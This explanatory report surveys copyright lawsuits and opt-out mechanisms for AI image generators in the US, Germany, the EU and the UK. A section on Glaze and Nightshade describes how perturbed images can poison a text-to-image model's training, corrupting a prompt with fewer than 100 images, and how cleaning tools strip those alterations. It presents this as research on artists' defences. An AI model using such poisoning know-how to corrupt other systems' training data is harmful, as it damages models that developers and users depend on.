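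Against the inducement claim, the companies cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on video recorders, under which selling a device with substantial lawful uses does not by itself prove an intent to infringe. Orrick found the comparison unhelpful so early in the case. The artists allege that Stable Diffusion, unlike a video recorder, was built to a significant extent from copyrighted works and draws on them whenever it runs. He left for later the question of whether any copying was a glitch, as Stability AI contended, or part of the design. The inducement claim has since become harder to win, because in March 2026 the Supreme Court limited secondary liability in a case about an internet provider. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney is relying on that ruling against the film studios.

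The claim about signatures, watermarks and captions failed because the artists could not identify an output identical to one of their pictures. Orrick followed other California judges who hold that leaving a signature off a different picture does not remove it from the original, though he acknowledged the law was unsettled. A similar claim by a 3D artist against Meta also failed in 2026, at least in its first version, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

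The artists also made more unusual claims against Midjourney under trade mark law, for false endorsement and over trade dress. Trade dress is a product's distinctive look, which the law can protect when buyers take it as a sign of who made the product. Andersen, for instance, described the look of her comics as simple, cartoony and often black and white, with a dark-haired, big-eyed young woman in a striped shirt. Midjourney's chief executive had posted a list of 4,700 artists whose styles the generator could supposedly produce, including five of the plaintiffs. Orrick agreed that nobody owns "simple, cartoony drawings", but he allowed the trade dress claim because of the combination of features and because Midjourney had used the artists' names. He also noted a leading treatise's view that courts have almost always refused trade mark protection for an artist's style. Since copyright does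 not protect style either, the trade dress claim is probably the weakest still in the case. The false endorsement claim is stronger because it concerns the use of real people's names to promote a product.

The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman cautioned that all of this rests on a low pleading standard and does not address the merits of fair use. DeviantArt had asked Orrick to find fair use straight away, but he refused to without evidence.

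### The evidence and the timetable

Gathering that evidence has been slow. By January 2026, when eight artists remained in the case, Runway had handed over more than 60 terabytes of LAION data and Stability AI about 100, according to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). The artists complained that Stability AI's share came as over 260,000 objects with no index, and Stability AI replied that it kept the data that way. The artists also said they had trouble finding a qualified machine learning expert willing to testify.

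In June 2025 a magistrate judge decided that Midjourney need not hand over training sets from sources other than LAION, because the artists had sued only over LAION, according to midpage's summary, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025). If later versions of Midjourney learned mainly from other pictures, a win for the artists might have little bearing on those versions. In January 2026 the artists asked to amend their complaint again to add what they called new evidence of copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt.

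In February 2026 Orrick moved the hearing on summary judgment (a decision without a trial when the facts are not genuinely in dispute) from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits, then put the case last on its list of those approaching a decision on fair use. An order of 28 September 2026 postponed the hearing again, to 29 September 2027, with the first expert reports due on 8 December 2026 and the motions on 17 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Orrick has set no trial date, but he wrote that he does "not expect to grant any further continuances".

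At the same hearing he will consider whether the artists can represent a class, which they estimate has millions of members. The companies say that questions about individual works, such as who owns each one, would outweigh whatever the class has in common. A lot of money depends on his decision, because American law sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work that its owner registered in time. A million such works would mean at least $750 million. But few people register the pictures they post online, so the group that could claim these sums may be much smaller than the class.

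### Purpose: what the copying was for

Fair use is a defence, so the companies have to prove it. Under the Copyright Act, courts must consider the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. Courts have no formula for combining these factors, but they usually give the most weight to purpose and market effect.

When courts consider the purpose of a use, they ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something different from the original, and whether it is commercial. The artists' best precedent is the Supreme Court's 2023 decision for the photographer Lynn Goldsmith in the dispute over Warhol's portraits of Prince. The Warhol Foundation had licensed one of the portraits to a magazine, as Goldsmith did with her own photographs, and this shared purpose counted heavily against the foundation even though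 Warhol had changed the picture. An illustrator who sells pictures for book covers can similarly argue that the generator supplies pictures for the same purpose. In a brief filed in the litigation over OpenAI's training data, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that training is not transformative and that the Goldsmith decision undermines the earlier fair use rulings on which AI companies rely.

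The companies reply that the relevant use is the training, during which nobody looks at the pictures. The software uses them to adjust weights and mostly learns general things, such as how cloth folds. The companies can also cite two decisions by the federal appeals court for California, which held that image search engines may copy whole photographs to show as thumbnails because a thumbnail helps people find a picture and does not replace it. Those decisions bind Orrick. But unlike a search engine, which sends its users to the original, a generator gives them something to use instead.

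In June 2025 two judges in Orrick's district considered whether training language models on books was fair use, and both found the training highly transformative. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later. Orrick may find these rulings persuasive but doesn't have to follow them.

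The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has since ruled the other way about a different kind of tool. Ross Intelligence had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing service, and on 29 September 2026 the court held that this was not fair use. Ross's tool did not generate text (Sterne Kessler, *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*). The court distinguished it from generative AI, The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), and the court's rulings do not bind judges in California. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, therefore reads the decision much too broadly, as a rule against unlicensed AI training wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

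Image generators fall somewhere between Bartz and Ross. Using one to make a birthday card looks more like Bartz, while a generator that had learned from stock photographs and replaced them in advertisements would look more like Ross. A general-purpose model does both, and the court will have to decide how much weight to give each use. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), written for the OpenAI litigation, that judges should look at outputs "under realistic conditions". That standard would matter a good deal for pictures, because judges would discount extraction experiments that used the exact captions of heavily duplicated pictures, but not requests for famous characters, which people make all the time.

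### The work and the amount taken

The nature of the work favours the artists, because copyright protects imaginative works, such as fantasy paintings, more strongly than factual ones. This factor would help a catalogue photographer less than it helps Andersen. The companies can answer that the artists had already published their pictures, and that this factor seldom decides a case.

The amount taken doesn't clearly favor the artists, even though the companies copied entire pictures. Courts accept complete copying when the purpose requires it, as it did for the search engines, and a model can't learn composition from part of a picture. How much of the original reaches the public matters more, and the magistrate judge took the same approach to fair use when she limited access to Midjourney's data.

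The book cases are of limited help to the companies on this point. The authors who sued Anthropic did not claim that its chatbot had given anyone an infringing copy, and in the Meta case, experts could not get the model to reproduce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Image generators have returned near-copies of entire photographs, so a plaintiff whose own picture was reproduced would have evidence that neither group of authors had. The Andersen artists have so far relied on images that resemble their work, generated when a user types their names.

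### Lost sales and licence fees

Fair use is much less likely if the copying damages the market for the original. The most obvious damage occurs when a customer generates a near-copy of a print instead of buying it. This surely happens, but the low extraction rates suggest it costs most artists very little.

Lost licence fees could be worth more. If a developer would otherwise have paid for training pictures, the owner has lost that payment. But every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee, so if that loss always counted, no one could win on fair use. Courts therefore count only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. They disagree about whether the market for training data qualifies. In the Ross case, the trial judge wrote in a revised ruling of February 2025 that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (Ballard Spahr, 2025).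 Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training.

In the OpenAI litigation, the Copyright Alliance says robust markets for training licences already exist, while Sag says licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Both could be right about pictures, because a developer can license 100,000 photographs from one agency in a single contract but could not find and pay the owners of five billion pictures. A stock agency therefore has a stronger claim to lost licence fees than an illustrator with a website.

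### Market dilution

Market dilution is a broader theory of harm, under which generated works can flood a market and reduce demand for human work even if no output copies an existing image. Suppose an illustrator sells 40 book covers a year at $500 each, then loses $10,000 a year because publishers start generating half of those covers with AI. If none of the generated covers resembles hers, she has no claim over the outputs, but she can argue that the company built a competing product by copying her pictures without permission.

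Chhabria gave this theory its strongest judicial support so far, although the authors lost the case. He said that because Meta's use was so transformative, they had to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. He thought plaintiffs with better evidence would often win in other cases. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) makes clear that the ruling covered only the thirteen authors who had sued. Alsup had rejected the idea two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. He said copyright does not prevent that kind of competition.

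In a May 2025 report, released before either ruling, the US Copyright Office concluded that some AI training would be fair use and some would not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes. The Office thought that training research models was likely to be fair use if their outputs contained no protected expression. Commercial training on vast numbers of works to make competing material was likely not fair use, especially if the developer had obtained the works illegally. The Office accepted dilution as a form of market harm, while admitting that the theory was untested. It added that imitating an artist's style could damage the artist's market, even though style itself is free to use. The report does not bind courts, but they can adopt its reasoning.

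The best objection to dilution is that copying this illustrator's work seems to have caused her no loss. If Stability AI had left out her 50 pictures and kept the other 160 million, the generator would compete with her just as well. Sag similarly calls individual rights a poor fit for speculative collective harms. The artists can answer that the Supreme Court told judges in 1994 to ask what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Judges would then consider the combined loss if every developer could copy every illustrator. A class action would also suit a collective harm better than a suit by thirteen individual authors did, provided that Orrick certifies the class.

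The artists would still need figures that separate the effect of generators from everything else that moves the price of illustration, and that show the fall came from training on protected work. A model trained only on licensed pictures and old paintings might have undercut them too. Without expert evidence on these points, they risk losing as the writers who sued Meta did.

### Who may get a ruling first

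By early December 2026, no American court had decided whether training an image generator is fair use, or whether such a model's weights contain copies of its training images. European law deals with training through specific exceptions, so decisions there do not settle the question in the United States.

A judge may well rule on fair use in another case before Andersen. Getty Images accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reported that a judge let most of Getty's American suit proceed in April 2026. The hearing on motions that could decide that case was scheduled for 13 July 2027, eleven weeks before Andersen's, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). Authors and artists are also suing Google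 together. In October 2026 they were still waiting to hear whether they could proceed as a class, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026).

An even earlier chance comes from a suit by Evox, a company that photographs cars. It sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026 over about 104,000 photographs. All but Hugging Face moved to dismiss on 12 October, and PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) gives 11 January 2027 as the hearing date. Stability AI wants the judge to declare the training fair use as a matter of law, which Orrick refused to do for DeviantArt. It also says Evox is trying to own a "look" of white backgrounds, standard lighting and a fixed camera height. This argument is stronger against catalogue photographs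 than it would be against Andersen's comics. But Evox already licenses its photographs, so it can point to an actual business, which many illustrators can't.

The judge could also decide the case without ruling on fair use. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and Stability AI argues that this deadline passed in October 2025, because both Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022. Courts in California generally count the three years from when the owner discovered the copying or reasonably should have, so the argument depends on when a car photographer should have checked a list of five billion links. If Stability AI wins this argument, other owners who have not yet sued over the first versions of Stable Diffusion may also be too late.

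## Kneschke v. LAION and opting out of training in Europe

LAION-5B, the list of links at issue in the American artists' case, is also the subject of a German lawsuit. European Union law has no general fair use defence, but it permits "text and data mining", the automated analysis of digital works. In most cases, the owner of a work can refuse.

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found "heaps" of his pictures in a LAION dataset in April 2023, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He asked LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, to remove them. LAION replied that it kept only links to pictures on the public web, and Kneschke sued over one of the photographs.

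LAION's reply was accurate about the finished dataset but left out how the association had built it. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, describes the process. LAION took an American list of web addresses and picture descriptions, downloaded the pictures, and used software to filter out those that matched their descriptions poorly. It then published the addresses and descriptions of the remaining 5.85 billion pairs. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded a preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock agency whose website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". The lawsuit concerns that download, whether or not anybody later trained a generator on the picture.

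### Two exceptions for data mining

Articles 3 and 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive both permit copying for data mining, on different terms:

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, and institutions such as museums and libraries | Anyone |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose, including a commercial one |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
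| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes; online, the opt-out should be machine-readable |

Germany implemented Article 3 in Section 60d of its Copyright Act and Article 4 in Section 44b. A university can copy a photographer's pictures for research even if she forbids it on her website, but a company that relies on Article 4 to train a commercial generator must leave them out if she has validly opted out.

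### The Hamburg rulings

LAION argued that the copy was only temporary, that it was data mining, and that Kneschke had implicitly consented by putting the picture online, according to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny*. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024 under the research exception. It held that creating a dataset to give away is non-commercial even if companies then use it commercially, according to the translation in Pesch (2025), *The case of LAION*.

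The judges also commented on the agency's ban, although they did not need to. They were inclined to think that a ban written in ordinary language could be machine-readable, since software can now interpret it. This was the most encouraging part of the judgment for photographers, even though Kneschke lost the case.

The Higher Regional Court removed most of that encouragement on 10 December 2025, when it dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It relied on both exceptions, not just the one for research, as CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* notes. Checking a caption against a picture already produces information about whether the two match, so the court could treat LAION's download as data mining without deciding whether training a generator is data mining too. The court also found that Kneschke had not shown that software could read the ban in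 the second half of 2021.

That reasoning makes the validity of an opt-out depend on what software could read at the time. The same sentence might well bind a developer today, when any language model can read it, but the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on pictures that LAION had catalogued years earlier. The rule is fair to developers, who can't obey a notice that their software can't detect, but it is hard on photographers, who have to prove what someone else's software could read at the time.

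Even a perfect notice would not have won Kneschke the case, because nobody can opt out of the research exception. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* describes that exception as "broad and unrestricted". Critics call such arrangements data laundering, because a non-profit gathers the material under generous rules and companies then profit from it. The appeal judges thought that commercial use simply came with LAION's open-source approach. A company that trains on LAION's list also makes its own copies and needs its own exception for them, which further weakens the critics' complaint. But the photographer has little chance of finding out that the company made those copies.

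### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal, according to heise online's *AI Training*. *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals* (Preiss, 2025) reports that Kneschke confirmed within two weeks that he would appeal. The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, says the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, agreed that the download was a reproduction. The remaining question was whether an exception justified it.

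Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. LAION seems to have the better argument, at least under the German statute, which defines mining as the analysis of "one or more" works. But the directive's definition lacks those words, and German judges have to read their statute in line with the directive.

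The court will announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The decision may not be final. Koch said at the hearing that the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which could easily add another two years.

### What a crawler can read

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and collects what it finds there. Suppose a photographer writes "No one may use my pictures to train AI" at the bottom of her home page. A person understands this at once, but a simple crawler treats it as more text to collect. The usual machine-readable alternative is a small file called robots.txt, which sits at a fixed address on the site:

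```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /photos/

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to gather training data, requests this file before visiting the site. It finds a group of rules under its own name, so it skips every address that begins with /photos/. A search engine's crawler finds no group under its name, so it follows the rules under the asterisk and may crawl the whole site.

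A photographer who blocks AI crawlers by name in her website's robots.txt file doesn't block those she has never heard of. She could block all crawlers by putting "Disallow" under the asterisk, but then her pictures would also disappear from most search engines, where she finds her customers. In 2024, an Amsterdam court held that publishers in the Netherlands had not validly opted out against a news-monitoring company they were suing, because they had blocked several AI crawlers by name but not that company's.

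Other signals state the forbidden purpose instead of naming the crawler. Under the TDM Reservation Protocol, a web page carries a line such as this in its code:

```
<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
```

The 1 signals to any crawler that supports the protocol that the owner reserves the right to mine the page. Photographers can also write a similar statement into the picture file, so that copies of the file include it, but many websites strip out such data when a user uploads a picture. And a program that works through a ready-made list of picture links, as LAION's did, may never open the page with the photographer's notice.

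### What the code of practice asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include large image generators, to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to identify and respect opt-outs. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to do this. Developers who don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act's requirements.

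Under the code's copyright chapter, signatories agree to write a copyright policy and put somebody in charge of it. Their crawlers must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and must avoid sites that authorities have recognised as persistent commercial pirates. They must obey robots.txt and other machine-readable signals that are technically workable and widely used by rights holders. Signatories also agree to give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

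Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing protected training content, and they prohibit infringing uses in their terms. If they release a model as open source, they have to warn about such uses in its documentation. The code doesn't specify a filter or a maximum failure rate, so two companies with very different filters could both claim to comply. It also doesn't cover trade marks.

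The code also has a gap for datasets crawled by someone else, which is where Kneschke's case arose. A late draft asked signatories to enquire about such datasets, but the final version left this out. The promise to obey robots.txt covers a signatory's own crawlers, not those that a supplier used years ago. The duty in the AI Act is wider, so a developer could comply with the code on this point and still face an argument that it had breached the Act.

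The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Mistral and Bria, which trains its image generator on licensed pictures. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Midjourney and Stability AI, which the artists were suing in California, were not on the list, so they had not accepted the promise about outputs at that point.

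### Like Company v. Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice concerns news articles. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, which looks up web pages to answer questions about current events. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's only specific example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini mentioned a 25-metre pool and worried critics, neither of which was in the article.

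In April 2025 a Budapest court sent four questions to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, two about whether training on press articles needs permission and two about the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice in the case, published his proposed answers on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the judges not answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles and because the publisher's right covers only "online use", which does not include training. He discussed training anyway, but warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of these views were provisional. He thought that the data mining exception permits training as a rule.

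A regional court in Munich had taken a narrower view in 2025, in the music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI. According to the headnote published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the exception covers compiling the training data but not the training itself. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar on this point, opting out becomes the main way for European copyright owners to keep their work out of a commercial model.

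In his reasoning on outputs, Szpunar distinguished facts from expression, so anyone may repeat the news but not a publisher's way of telling it. He proposed two ways a chatbot's use of an article could infringe the publisher's right to control copying, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The chatbot may have obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or its answer may reuse the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. If its answers systematically reuse expression in this way, the provider also infringes the right to make the article available to the public.

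He would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against the copying. This test resembles the commitment on outputs in the code but may be stricter, because a safeguard that a company considers proportionate may not work.

Szpunar's opinion was only partly a defeat for Google, though Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented it as one. He rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license any article they leave open to the public. But he also indicated that the dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe, and his view of training favours developers.

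A court would need to adapt his test somewhat before applying it to pictures. A chatbot can lawfully extract and retell the facts in a news article, but an illustration may contain hardly any facts, so a generator that uses one as a reference has less that it can lawfully take. On the other hand, a studio might struggle to show that a picture of its character on a T-shirt is a substitute for seeing the film. The opinion also concerns a special right for press publishers, and Like Company made no claim under ordinary copyright.

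The opinion does not bind the judges. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation, and the court had not ruled by early December 2026. Before the opinion came out, the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned that a rash judgment could push Europe into a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, and still leave unsettled whether creators consent or get paid.

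### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists would rather not rely on crawler operators to respect their opt-outs. Researchers at the University of Chicago built two free programs that these artists can use to alter their images before posting them.

Glaze is meant to stop people from imitating an artist's style. An imitator typically takes an existing generator and trains it a little further on a few dozen of her pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues explained the defence in *Glaze* (2023). Suppose she paints soft watercolours. The software first makes a temporary version of her picture in a very different style, such as thick oil paint. It then looks for a faint change to the original that makes a model perceive it as the oil version. In simplified form, it solves

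$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_T)\big\|^2 \quad\text{with the visible change at most } p$$

Here $x$ is her picture, $x_T$ is the oil version and $\delta$ is the change to the pixels. The network $\Phi$ turns a picture into the numbers from which a generator learns, and $p$ limits how noticeable the change is to a person. A buyer still sees a watercolour, but the imitator's generator learns an oil-painting style. The team tested Glaze with more than 1,000 artists and reported that it disrupted over 92% of imitations, and over 85% when the imitator tried to counter it.

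Nightshade is more aggressive. It alters a picture of a dog, for example, so that a model processes it as a cat, but leaves the caption unchanged. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to produce cats when users ask for dogs. In *Nightshade* (2024), Shan and a partly different team needed fewer than 100 altered pictures to corrupt a prompt in SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. This worked because even a huge training set contains few pictures of any one thing. However, the team further trained an existing model on a much smaller set than the original one, and a commercial developer that screens its data would be a harder target. Nightshade also doesn't hide the artist's own work. Its makers intended it as a deterrent that would make ignoring an opt-out expensive.

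Later tests were much less favourable. Hönig, Rando and colleagues found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024) that ordinary image processing, which took little effort or skill, removed most of the protection provided by Glaze and two similar tools. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, which recognised images altered with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove most of the alterations.

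There are two general reasons to expect this. First, the change has to be faint enough for buyers not to mind, so software can often remove it without spoiling the picture. Second, the artist can't update the protection on copies that other people have already saved, and they can wait for a better cleaning method or for a generator that processes pictures differently. Glaze's developers say it is not a permanent solution. It may still be worth using, because it takes the artist little effort and will stop an imitator who doesn't bother to clean the pictures.

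### Does opting out work?

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, makes the economic case for opt-outs. Biga argues that they let developers use any picture whose owner hasn't objected, without licensing each one first, while owners who do object keep control. He adds that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so the law can also protect creators after training. But he insists that opt-outs need a standard, machine-readable form, and he concedes that any rule that makes training data easier to get leaves less for its owners.

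For most existing pictures, the opt-out came too late to give owners much control. Germany's opt-out rule took effect in June 2021, and LAION was downloading pictures within months. OpenAI did not announce the name GPTBot until August 2023, so nobody could have blocked it by name before then. Opting out today affects future downloads, but it doesn't remove a picture from a model already trained on it, or from copies of that model on other people's computers.

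Opt-outs also work only if developers respect them. A crawler can ignore a robots.txt file or evade it by giving a false name. The AI Act puts legal pressure on large developers to comply, but a copyright owner usually can't see a training set and so can't tell whether they did. Many artists also can't opt out this way. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that more than 60% were unfamiliar with robots.txt. Most of the artists' websites it examined ran on services that don't let their customers edit the file.

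The hardest problem is that a notice on a website covers only the copies on that site, not every copy of the copyrighted work. Kneschke's photograph was on an agency's site, so the agency decided what the notice said. Any customer who buys such a photograph may put it on another site that has no notice. A public register that identified the pictures themselves, wherever they appeared, would help with exact copies but not with fan art of a studio's characters.

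Opting out helps owners who want to be paid mainly by giving them something to bargain with, since a developer has no reason to buy a licence for work it can use for free. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises Szpunar's opinion for assuming that press publishers can bargain with Google. He says no competition authority has found that they can. Individual photographers have even less bargaining power, because a developer loses little by removing one photographer's work from a list of 5.85 billion pictures.

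## Getty Images v. Stability AI and whether a model is an infringing copy

Getty Images, which licenses pictures to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses, has far more bargaining power than a single photographer. Its websites hold hundreds of millions of photographs, illustrations and videos. On 16 January 2023, three days after the artists sued in California, Getty sued Stability AI in London for copying millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. The High Court eventually answered a much narrower copyright question, which was whether a finished model can be an infringing copy of its training pictures even if it contains none of them.

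### What Getty dropped

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith heard the case in June 2025. Getty dropped most of its copyright claims shortly before closing arguments, as she recounts in her High Court judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

Getty dropped the training claim because UK copyright covers only acts in the UK, and Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training there. Stability said that it had downloaded the pictures to rented Amazon servers abroad, and that the chips doing the training had made further temporary copies there. It made no difference that Stability is a British company. Stability admitted that it had trained on at least some of Getty's pictures, and it did not contest the 17 sample works that Getty had chosen.

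The claim over outputs ended differently, after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced pictures Getty said infringed its copyright. Getty accepted that this gave it most of what it could have won. But the block did not apply to downloaded copies of the model, and people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times by October 2022. A claim over Getty's database rights depended on the other two claims and ended with them.

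The two sides later argued about why Getty had abandoned these claims. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a High Court of Justice ruling of 16 December 2025, Smith dismissed the claims and made clear that she had never adjudicated them, so nobody can cite the case as approval of unlicensed training. *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (University of London, 2026) nevertheless concludes that AI companies can avoid UK copyright law by training abroad. This seems right about the training itself, but a model that contains a copy of a picture could still infringe once it is brought into the UK, and so could its outputs.

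### Can a download be an "article"?

Getty kept its claim of secondary infringement, which concerns people who import or deal in infringing copies that someone else made. Suppose a wholesaler imports posters of a photograph into the UK from a country where the photograph has no copyright protection, so printing them there was legal. Under section 27(3) of the UK's copyright act, the posters are still infringing copies if printing them in the UK would have infringed, and the wholesaler is liable if she knows or has reason to believe that they are infringing copies.

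Getty argued that Stability had offered Stable Diffusion's weights for download in the UK, and that making them there would have required copying Getty's pictures without a licence. The secondary infringement provisions of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 apply to an "article" that is an "infringing copy", so Getty had to show that the model was both.

Stability argued that an article has to be a physical object. The act does not define the word, and Getty pointed out that people also speak of news articles and articles of a constitution. Smith thought the word meant little on its own, so she looked at how the rest of the act treats copying. Under the act, copying a picture includes storing it electronically, so an infringing copy can be electronic too. She also relied on a 2004 decision in a case brought by Sony, which ruled that a memory chip was an infringing copy even though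 it held the copied data for only a fraction of a second. She concluded that an article can be intangible.

Developers lost this point, which also affects cases outside AI. If "article" covered only physical objects, a dealer in pirated photographs could avoid liability for secondary infringement by selling downloads instead of discs.

### Why the weights were not an infringing copy

Getty still lost, because Smith held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and the chip in the Sony case had held the copied data, however briefly. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* quotes Smith's conclusion that Stable Diffusion "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works. Training on the pictures had altered the model's weights, but the weights held only patterns learned from the pictures.

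Someone can infringe copyright while making a thing that is not itself a copy. An illustrator might photocopy a hundred photographs without permission, practise drawing from them, throw the photocopies away and fly to London with her sketchbook. The photocopies infringed, but the sketchbook does not unless one of her drawings copies a photograph. Smith found the analogies offered at trial unhelpful and refused to discuss them, but she drew much the same distinction.

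Getty's best answer comes from the Sony decision. The judge wrote that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made", and that it need not remain a copy afterwards. Getty could fairly say that making these weights involved copying on an enormous scale. But the judge was explaining why a chip that had once held a copy still counted, and he never suggested that an article could qualify without ever holding one. Smith's reading therefore fits the decision better, although Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) raises some doubts about it.

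On Getty's reading, a model trained on a single unlicensed photograph could become an infringing copy on arrival in the UK, even if it had learned nothing recognisable from that photograph and the training was lawful where it took place. A design studio that kept the model on its computers for business could also be liable once it had reason to believe the model was an infringing copy. Supporters of the claim would answer that rejecting it lets developers avoid UK copyright by renting servers abroad. This objection is serious, but it may be for Parliament to address.

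### What Getty conceded

The ruling rests on Getty's concession that Stable Diffusion was not a copy of its pictures and did not store any copies of them. Getty argued that it didn't need to show otherwise, because making the weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

The technical evidence was less favourable to Stability than the result suggests. The experts agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of billions of pictures, but also that the model can produce pictures "nearly identical" to its training pictures. They agreed that a network can use most of its weights to learn general patterns and the rest to memorise individual pictures. Researchers had recovered 107 near-copies from version 1.4, one of the versions in the case. Smith found that she had no evidence of the model having memorised any of Getty's works.

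She did not explain why Getty conceded the point. One likely reason is that a case based on memorisation would have covered only the pictures Getty could recover from the model, perhaps a handful, while its argument about how the weights were made covered millions. By dropping its claim over outputs, Getty also lost the most obvious way to prove memorisation, which is to compare the model's images with the originals.

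Smith held that a model which neither stores nor reproduces a work is not an infringing copy of that work. The judgment does not settle whether weights that have memorised a picture are a copy of it, so another photographer could sue over a memorised picture without disputing Smith's holding.

### The watermarks

Getty did better with its trade mark claims. Every preview on its websites carries a translucent grey banner with the name Getty Images or iStock, its other brand, and customers receive a picture without it only when they buy a licence. Some links in LAION's list led to these previews, so Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures with the banner.

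An image model can add a watermark banner even when the prompt, such as "a press photo of a minister at a summit", doesn't mention one. If many training pictures with similar captions had the same banner in the same style, the model learns that such a picture probably has one. The banner is far easier to memorise than any single photograph because it stays the same from picture to picture, while the ministers and summits vary. Classifier-free guidance then strengthens the features the model associates with the prompt, including the banner.

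Getty had agreed not to rely on prompts that contained its own trade marks. Stability argued that users would still have to try deliberately to get a watermark. Smith disagreed about the early versions. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* explains that she found memorisation and overfitting had made version 1 models produce watermarks often enough to matter, and that UK users had seen them. She found no such evidence for the later models. She therefore accepted that Stable Diffusion had memorised a Getty logo, but not that it had memorised a photograph.

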